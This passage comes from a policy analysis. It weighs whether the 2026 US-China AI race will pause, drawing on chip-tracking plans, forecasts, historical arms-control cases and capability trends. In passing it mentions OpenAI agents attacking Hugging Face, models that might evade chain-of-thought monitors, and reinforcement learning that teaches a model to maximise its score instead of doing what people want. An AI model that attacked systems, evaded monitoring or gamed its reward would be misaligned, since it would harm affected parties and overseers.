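The same export controls can make an agreement with China harder to reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the less influence Washington has when it offers to loosen the controls or threatens to tighten them.

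Controls therefore suit a plan in which the United States slows down alone while it has a lead of several months. They are less suited to a plan that needs China's consent, unless the United States is willing to relax them as part of the deal.

### A verified slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who leads the project, acknowledged in Axios' *First look* that his audience would probably not listen.

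The plan assumes that neither country trusts the other, so it relies on tracking chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would do this:

- They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design advanced chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow each chip to a licensed customer.
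- They would find the existing chips, mostly in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5%.
- They would move almost all chips to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. The equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing would take another one or two years to develop.

Under the plan, existing companies would keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use models of that level to work on alignment before going further. Companies would also disclose almost everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

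The 1.5% of chips that a country could hide limits how long the deal can work, because better algorithms would let those chips do more. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, then after about six years the hidden chips could do as much as the country's whole stock could at the start. If it doubled every two years, that would take about twelve. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would need more than a decade to produce runaway self-improvement. That seems plausible only if research on better methods also slows. The plan includes measures to slow that research, but one critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks they are too weak because researchers could still publish their discoveries.

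Politics may be a greater obstacle than verification. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a large American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The plan's supporters reply that China is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. That explains why China might sign, but not why the United States would give up its lead, unless its government came to fear the race more than a tie. In the scenario, a series of alarming models persuades it, whereas the real alarms of 2026 led to a voluntary accord and tighter chip controls.

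Some critics also object that tracking every advanced chip would amount to an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this charge. The tracking would mainly affect large data centres, so it would be much less intrusive than monitoring what people do on their own computers. But if ordinary hardware became powerful enough to train dangerous models, enforcing the deal could require that kind of monitoring.

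### Laws already passed

The AI laws now in force or soon to take effect do little to slow development. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. California's law took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Complying takes some staff time, but the laws don't require anyone to postpone a training run.

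Companies can also comply without changing much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that a developer could submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice. Independent audits of risk reports would make this harder, but they would slow developers down only if a bad audit had consequences.

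The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. That power concerns sales in Europe, so a developer could continue training elsewhere, but the threat of losing European customers might make it more careful. The EU has delayed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

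Liability for harm can slow a developer, because the risk of an expensive lawsuit is a reason to test more before release. Amodei wants any new law to leave this liability in place even for companies that comply. But courts usually act after the harm, and they rarely have reason to examine a model that has never left the company.

### The case against a government slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown worry most about losing the American lead. Bessent argues that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. On this view, a slowdown weakens the defenders while the attackers' models continue to improve. This is a strong argument against a long pause that leaves China out, but a weaker one against the 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait would set American companies back about four months, and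 China is about seven months behind. Safety work could continue during the wait, and Congress could exempt defensive cyber research.

Others distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who thinks frontier rules would protect established companies, also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker). An administration with the power to block training could use it against a company it disliked. In June, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also accepted that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. A fixed wait leaves officials less discretion than a licence does, although an agency's power to extend the wait would restore some of it.

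Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a four-month delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Astral Codex Ten adds that societies which hold back technology have often suffered poverty and early death as a result, and that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

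Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a four-month delay would lead to a million deaths because cures arrive later, and that an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. That is a small reduction for anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and expects researchers to use the time well. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that researchers would learn nothing useful in four months, would reasonably oppose even a short delay.

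## How probable an uninterrupted race is

Few people have published a probability of an uninterrupted race. Forecasters have instead estimated the chance of particular events that would end it, such as a treaty between the United States and China. Most of these forecasts come from small groups, and nearly all were made before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Forecasts of a common limit

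The website Metaculus combines volunteers' probabilities into one figure. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a market where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. It has the strictest definition of a limit, which requires either that the US, China, the EU and the UK all adopt a binding halt or cap with real enforcement, or that a smaller coalition adopt one and commit to coercing everyone else. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* covers a US-China agreement that restricts frontier research to reduce extinction risk.

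| Event | Source and date | People | Probability | Equivalent monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% | 0.3% |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 110 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Enforced international moratorium before 2034 | Manifold, March 2026 | 9 | 23% | 0.3% |
| US-China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | Manifold, March 2026 | 10 | 6% | 0.6% |
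| US restricts computing capacity before 2050 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 106 | 39.9% | 0.2% |

The last column gives the constant monthly chance that would produce the same probability by the end date. At these rates, the race would have an 86% to 97% chance of running uninterrupted for 24 months.

The true chance of an interruption is probably somewhat higher, because each forecast covers only one way for the race to end. A US law that bound American developers but not Chinese ones could meet the terms of only the last question in the table, and it might not be enough to interrupt the race. On Metaculus, 49 forecasters expected the American lead to be only about two months at the start of 2027, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of seven. If the forecasters are right, some Chinese developers count as leading under the six-month rule, and a US law alone would leave the race uninterrupted.

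Forecasts on similar questions can differ widely. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030. On a separate Metaculus question, 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the two countries would sign such a treaty by 2030. The second figure should be higher because countries can sign a treaty without joining it, but a gap this large probably has more to do with how few people answered.

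Academic studies have generally found prediction markets to be well calibrated, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). But that evidence comes from elections, where one Texas Senate race drew nearly $67 million in bets, whereas the two Manifold markets had nine and ten traders.

### Forecasts of pauses, and what experts have estimated

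The odds on a unilateral pause were much higher in 2026 than in 2025, though for a looser definition of a pause. In November 2025, 85 people on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three companies would announce a pause before 2026, for safety reasons, on all training runs above a certain size. None did. For 2026, Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, counted a safety pause on any model at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. The price in June was 13%, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning that summer appears to meet Kalshi's definition. This doesn't prove that the price was wrong, since events with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight.

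By 10 October, traders on another exchange, Polymarket, put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had delayed a pretraining run, though people could reasonably disagree about whether a delayed start is a pause.

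An agreement among the companies would matter more for the race. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's market *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* gave a 14% chance that three labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. None did, and Metaculus resolved its version of the question "No".

Expert panels have mostly not estimated how likely an uninterrupted race is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adopts new safeguards. That figure measures how dangerous a race would be, not how long it will last. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (2023) addressed the question more directly. Its forecasters were moderately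 pessimistic about leading labs coordinating to slow down, and pessimistic about a treaty that included the United States and China.

Individual researchers publish odds of disaster more readily than odds of a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Experts tend to hedge about a slowdown without giving a number. For example, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds "Don't count them out either" in its headline.

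### Earlier attempts at restraint

Six historical cases offer another way to estimate the chance of a slowdown. They differ in the number of competitors, how much the winner stood to gain and how easily others could detect cheating.

| Case | Competitors | Prize for breaking ranks | Visibility of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Academic laboratories in several countries | Scientific credit, little money | Fairly high, since scientists publish | Held for seven months, then safety rules replaced it |
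| Nuclear arms control, from 1963 | Mainly two superpowers | Very large | High for missiles, low for warheads | Limits came slowly, and arsenals eventually shrank |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few dozen countries at first, with few large producers | Moderate, because substitutes existed | High, through air samples | Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Many laboratories and clinics | Small | Low for attempts, higher for births | No confirmed birth |
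| Soviet bioweapons after the 1972 convention | Mainly two superpowers | Large if the other side disarmed | Very low | The Soviet Union expanded its programme |
| Call for a six-month AI pause, 2023 | A handful of companies | Very large | Low for training, high for releases | No frontier developer paused |

How much competitors stand to gain explains these results better than how many competitors there are. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Many laboratories depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Genentech, one of the first companies to make money from it, opened in 1976. Homeland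 Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts this case with AI, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

Cloning a person would also have made little money, and the technique rarely worked. Dolly the sheep, whose birth scientists announced in 1997, was the only live lamb from 277 attempts.

The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. CFCs were commercially valuable, but manufacturers could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted its members' trade in CFCs with nonmembers, which gave countries a commercial reason to join. Violations can be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

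Biological weapons were much easier to hide. The 1972 convention banned them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president admitted the truth in 1992.

Nuclear arms control is the closest match for AI, because there were few competitors and each thought the prize might decide its survival. The superpowers eventually accepted verified limits. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a possible AI treaty, compares inspectors watching a country decommission a data centre with the checks under the START treaties. But the first of those treaties took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, and Russia suspended its participation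 in the last one in 2023. The limits also applied to missiles that both sides had already built and could count. Data centres are about as easy to find as missile silos, but it is much harder to check what they are used for.

A call for a pause failed in 2023 under conditions much like today's. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It drew more than 25,000 signatures within five weeks, according to *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*. Elon Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year. In 2026 the chief executives themselves were asking for restraint, which weakens the 2023 failure as evidence about the next two years.

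Six famous cases are too few to give a percentage, and choosing different cases could make restraint look more or less common. Still, the six cases suggest that competitors seldom accept a binding limit within two years when the prize is very large.

### Whether people overestimate races

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, thinks people are too quick to assume that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists many technologies that societies have delayed or abandoned, including nuclear power, gene drives, geoengineering and some vaccines. One of her best examples is the genetic modification of people. It could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without a treaty.

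There are two reasonable replies to her argument, but neither refutes it. One is that genetic modification would take decades to produce benefits, whereas an AI developer can fall behind the frontier within months. The other is that many of her examples involved high costs or weak demand as well as restraint. Even so, in many of her cases, one country's regulators slowed their own industry without waiting for other countries. American regulators could do the same to AI developers, which would end the race as long as Chinese developers stayed more than six months behind.

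In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, uses two historical cases to warn that people can race against a rival who isn't racing. Leo Szilard and other physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, but Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND, a military research institute, feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four, about a tenth of the American number.

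The warning applies better to countries than to companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see each other's models and know that they are competing. It is much less clear whether China is racing to build superintelligence first. If American officials overestimated its ambitions, they would resist a slowdown that China might have accepted.

But correcting the mistake may not stop the race. The Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The Kennedy administration deployed about 1,000 new long-range missiles after learning that the Soviet missile lead did not exist. By then both programs had their own budgets, staff and purposes, as the AI companies do now.

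### An estimate in four steps

For a coordinated slowdown to happen, somebody with the power to bind every leading developer must want one (willingness), the necessary parties must accept the same terms (agreement), and someone must be able to check that developers comply (verification). The slowdown must then last (durability). The probabilities below are rough judgements for the 24 months from December 2026, and readers can substitute their own.

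The estimated probability of *willingness* to slow down is 30%. Most of the companies' leaders say they would accept a common slowdown, so the main obstacle is the US government. Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. Trump, who could veto a slowdown law, will be president for the whole period. The estimate isn't lower because Trump says he is open to "reasonable" regulation, the new Congress may press him, and a serious incident could change his mind.

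If the US government is willing to limit AI development, the estimated probability of an agreement is 50%. Congress could still fail to agree on a bill. If the limit needed China's consent, both governments would have to agree to more than statements of principle. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. The November 2026 understanding on military AI was much the same.

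*Verification, if they agree: 70%.* Within months, outside evaluators could probably check that American companies were observing a fixed waiting period. A deal with China would be harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

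*Durability (60%)* is the chance that a slowdown, once it began, would last at least a year. A new breakthrough or a change of government could end it sooner.

Multiplying the first three probabilities gives a 10.5% chance that a coordinated slowdown begins within 24 months. Including durability gives a 6% chance of a slowdown that lasts a year. Durability affects only how much the interruption matters, because a slowdown that collapsed after three months would still have interrupted the race.

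Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely, because people forget that success at one step makes the next easier. A government frightened enough to want a slowdown would also try harder to reach an agreement and spend more on verification. Raising the probability of agreement to 80% and of verification to 90% to account for this gives a 22% chance that a slowdown begins. On these judgements, the race has between a 78% and a 90% chance of running uninterrupted until December 2028. The forecasting platforms' figures imply a slightly higher range, but they predate the incidents and political changes of late 2026 and mostly do not account for a law that binds only American companies.

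### The monthly chance

Another way to test the estimate is to assume that a coordinated slowdown has the same chance of beginning every month. This illustrative table gives the probability that the race is still uninterrupted after one, two and four years:

| Chance per month | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 62% |
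| 2% | 78% | 62% | 38% |
| 4% | 61% | 38% | 14% |

The four-step estimate corresponds to a monthly chance of about 0.5% to 1% that a common limit begins. At 2%, an uninterrupted race is still more likely than not over two years. At 4%, a common limit would be 62% likely to begin by December 2028. Even if agreement and verification were certain, the US government would have to be 62% likely to become willing, about twice the figure used above.

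The chance will probably change over time, partly because of elections. A new Congress sits from January 2027, but a new president takes office only in January 2029, just after the 24-month period ends. The 48-month column is less reliable than the others because nearly half of that period falls under the next president, who could be far more or far less willing to slow down.

### What a warning incident could change

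A severe incident could raise the monthly chance of an interruption much more abruptly. Suppose that chance is normally 0.4% and rises to 6% for six months after a severe incident. Over 24 months, the race then has a 91% chance of continuing uninterrupted if there is no such incident and a 64% chance if there is one. If the probability of an incident is 30%, the overall chance of an uninterrupted race is 83%, so the possibility of an incident raises the chance of an interruption from about 9% to about 17%. Under these assumptions, the forecast depends heavily on how likely a severe incident is and how governments would respond to it.

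Past incidents have led to limits, though often slowly. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped bring about a ban within ten months on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. Underground tests continued because the superpowers could not agree on inspections. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, and it took effect more than three and a half years after the report. The White House accord, which is voluntary, followed the attack on Hugging Face within three months.

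Forecasters also doubt that governments would respond adequately. On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 34 people gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Disasters might still lead to new institutions. On Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established*, 86 people in July 2026 gave a 35% chance that one would be established with at least three G7 members. The page lists AI-related disasters among the factors that would make this more likely. But an organisation without power over developers would not interrupt the race.

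An incident could even speed up the race. American officials might conclude that the United States needed a larger lead if a Chinese model caused the incident, or if they thought better American models would have prevented it. A company or government could also hide what happened, as the Soviet Union did after the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

A clear warning might still come too late. The AI Futures Project estimates that equipment for monitoring chips is a year or two away, so governments that began work only after a disaster would have no quick way to enforce a deal with China. Meanwhile, developers could train several more generations of models. The first clear warning might also be a catastrophe too large to recover from.

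## How fast AI is advancing and how much competition adds

The race will probably continue over the next two years. Measurements differ on how fast AI is improving and on whether progress has sped up since 2024. How much of the speed comes from competition is even harder to work out.

### The pace of public models

Before April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year. It then rose by about 15 a year until the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That rate has roughly held since, with the top score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

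The change in 2024 came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and get much more reinforcement learning than earlier models did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three of four metrics. On the fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the data best. The test gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, so part of the acceleration on the other three metrics may reflect what they chose to train for.

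The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also roughly doubling their pace, and then caught up. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, when it learned to do reinforcement learning at scale, rather than the frontier as a whole doubling its pace twice.

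METR's time horizons have grown faster than the index, but estimates of how much faster depend on which models they include. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

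| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, recent models | About 3.5 months | About 10 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These differences compound quickly. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach about 11 hours on the original trend and nearly 300 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

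The faster estimates are based on fewer models, and the growth they describe may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale. Once it caught up, growth would return to the older trend, and the period of faster growth would have moved that trend forward by less than a year.

Results for the newest models cannot settle the question, because METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could report Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours". METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends largely on a few long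 tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

A horizon on test tasks may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam blames the choice of tasks, since benchmark tasks must be ones that software can score, and real work is messier. The comparison covers only four months, but it is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour test result as evidence that AI can work unsupervised for two days.

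### What perplexity measures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that developers usually keep secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers should track how well their models predict text after pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave the right tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 50% and 25%, the values of −ln *p* are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction would score 0. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss.

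OpenAI calculates the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table combines OpenAI's published values with capability scores from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The third column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
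|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| Model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | – |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki associates fluent conversation with a score of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity with scores below 0.8. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

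The loss fell by about 0.022 a year for three years, until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. These rates come from two straight lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted to OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

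One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that broke the trend, codenamed Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, an average of only 0.04 a year. A forecaster who extrapolates from 2026 alone assumes that OpenAI can sustain the pace of its best year without another backlog of research to draw on.

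The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer split the same file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 even if it predicted the file equally well. This could hide progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain a fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Although thezvi doubts this, OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

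### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, that none will pass until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They could move on to the next limit after reaching a milestone such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

If such a limit bound every leading developer, it would interrupt the race once one of them reached it. But Pachocki set no level or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not say how developers would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

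He acknowledged four weaknesses in the measure itself, which Mint's *Explained* lists:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, including reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence.

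Developers could largely solve the comparison problem. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own data, with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies with different tokenizers report the loss per byte of text instead. Developers would also need a broader test set than one company's code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 546 kinds of English text and code because a model's perplexity on one kind may not carry over to another.

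Loss also misses gains from later training, which is a more serious problem. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that the average benchmark scores of 30 public models rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text, but it predates the reasoning models. In OpenAI's figures, o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in capability. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, also warns developers not to blindly trust perplexity when choosing between models.

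Developers could also game the perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that cannot use the letter Z. It would have a poor perplexity score because it would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, but it could still be extremely capable. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, but that other pacing proposals would be better.

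In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. He fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. He would rather use a combination of tests of finished models, such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies, and a wait before a new model helps to build the next. That combination is harder to game but harder to turn into a single limit. Perplexity seems more useful as an early warning, because developers can measure it before they have taught a model how to use its abilities.

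### Compute and better methods

A developer can improve its models by using more compute or by getting more from the same compute. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), writing for Epoch AI, estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year (*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*). Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

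Compute is growing 4.5 times a year and efficiency 2.8 times, and the two gains multiply. Next year a developer can therefore train a model that would have taken nearly 13 times this year's compute with this year's methods. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, the multiple could be anywhere from about 7 to 26. Compute accounts for between 45% and 73% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

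Both estimates are old, and recent evidence suggests that better methods play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute had grown fourfold every year since GPT-4's release, a model in the autumn of 2026 would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁷, at least 26 times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models.

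Anthropic still needs a lot of compute, because developing the method took experiments that the figure for a single training run leaves out. A small model can also learn from a larger one's outputs, and so benefit indirectly from some of the larger model's compute. But a limit on the size of a training run would have done little to slow the development of these models, though a limit on total research compute might have done more.

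Dividing progress into compute and efficiency also works poorly for reasoning models. The efficiency estimate is based on how well models predict text, and by that measure OpenAI's models hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. As thezvi points out, their progress came mostly from reinforcement learning and from reasoning for longer before answering.

### Does competition make progress faster?

Nobody has observed a frontier AI industry without competitors, so any estimate of what competition adds depends on a model or a guess.

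Competition most plausibly speeds up AI progress by increasing investment. A developer that fears losing customers to a better model has reason to buy more chips, and sooner, than it would without competitors. Investors finance those purchases because they expect the next model to bring in revenue.

Rivals also have reason to devote more of their chips to research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more developers, a larger share of it goes towards speed.

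By Gould and Bostock's figures, a developer would gain about 37 days by skipping a two-week wait before its researchers can use a new model. Shortening the tests before release would gain less time, because the researchers may already be using the model.

Competition also wastes effort. Developers run many of the same experiments in secret and train models of roughly the same ability. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic needed about a year longer than OpenAI to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. A shared laboratory could have given the method to everyone at once. But separate teams may try more approaches, and one may succeed sooner than a single team would.

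Competition lowers prices, so customers use AI more, and serving them takes chips that could otherwise be used for research. But their payments also help companies buy more chips, so the net effect on research could go either way.

Competition alone has not guaranteed fast progress. OpenAI faced strong competitors from 2023 to 2025, and its pretraining loss barely fell. More competition probably speeds up progress overall, because it brings larger budgets that can pay for many failed experiments, but the evidence does not show by how much.

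### "Prizes, Shared Hazard"

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most explicit estimate. It models three developers during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

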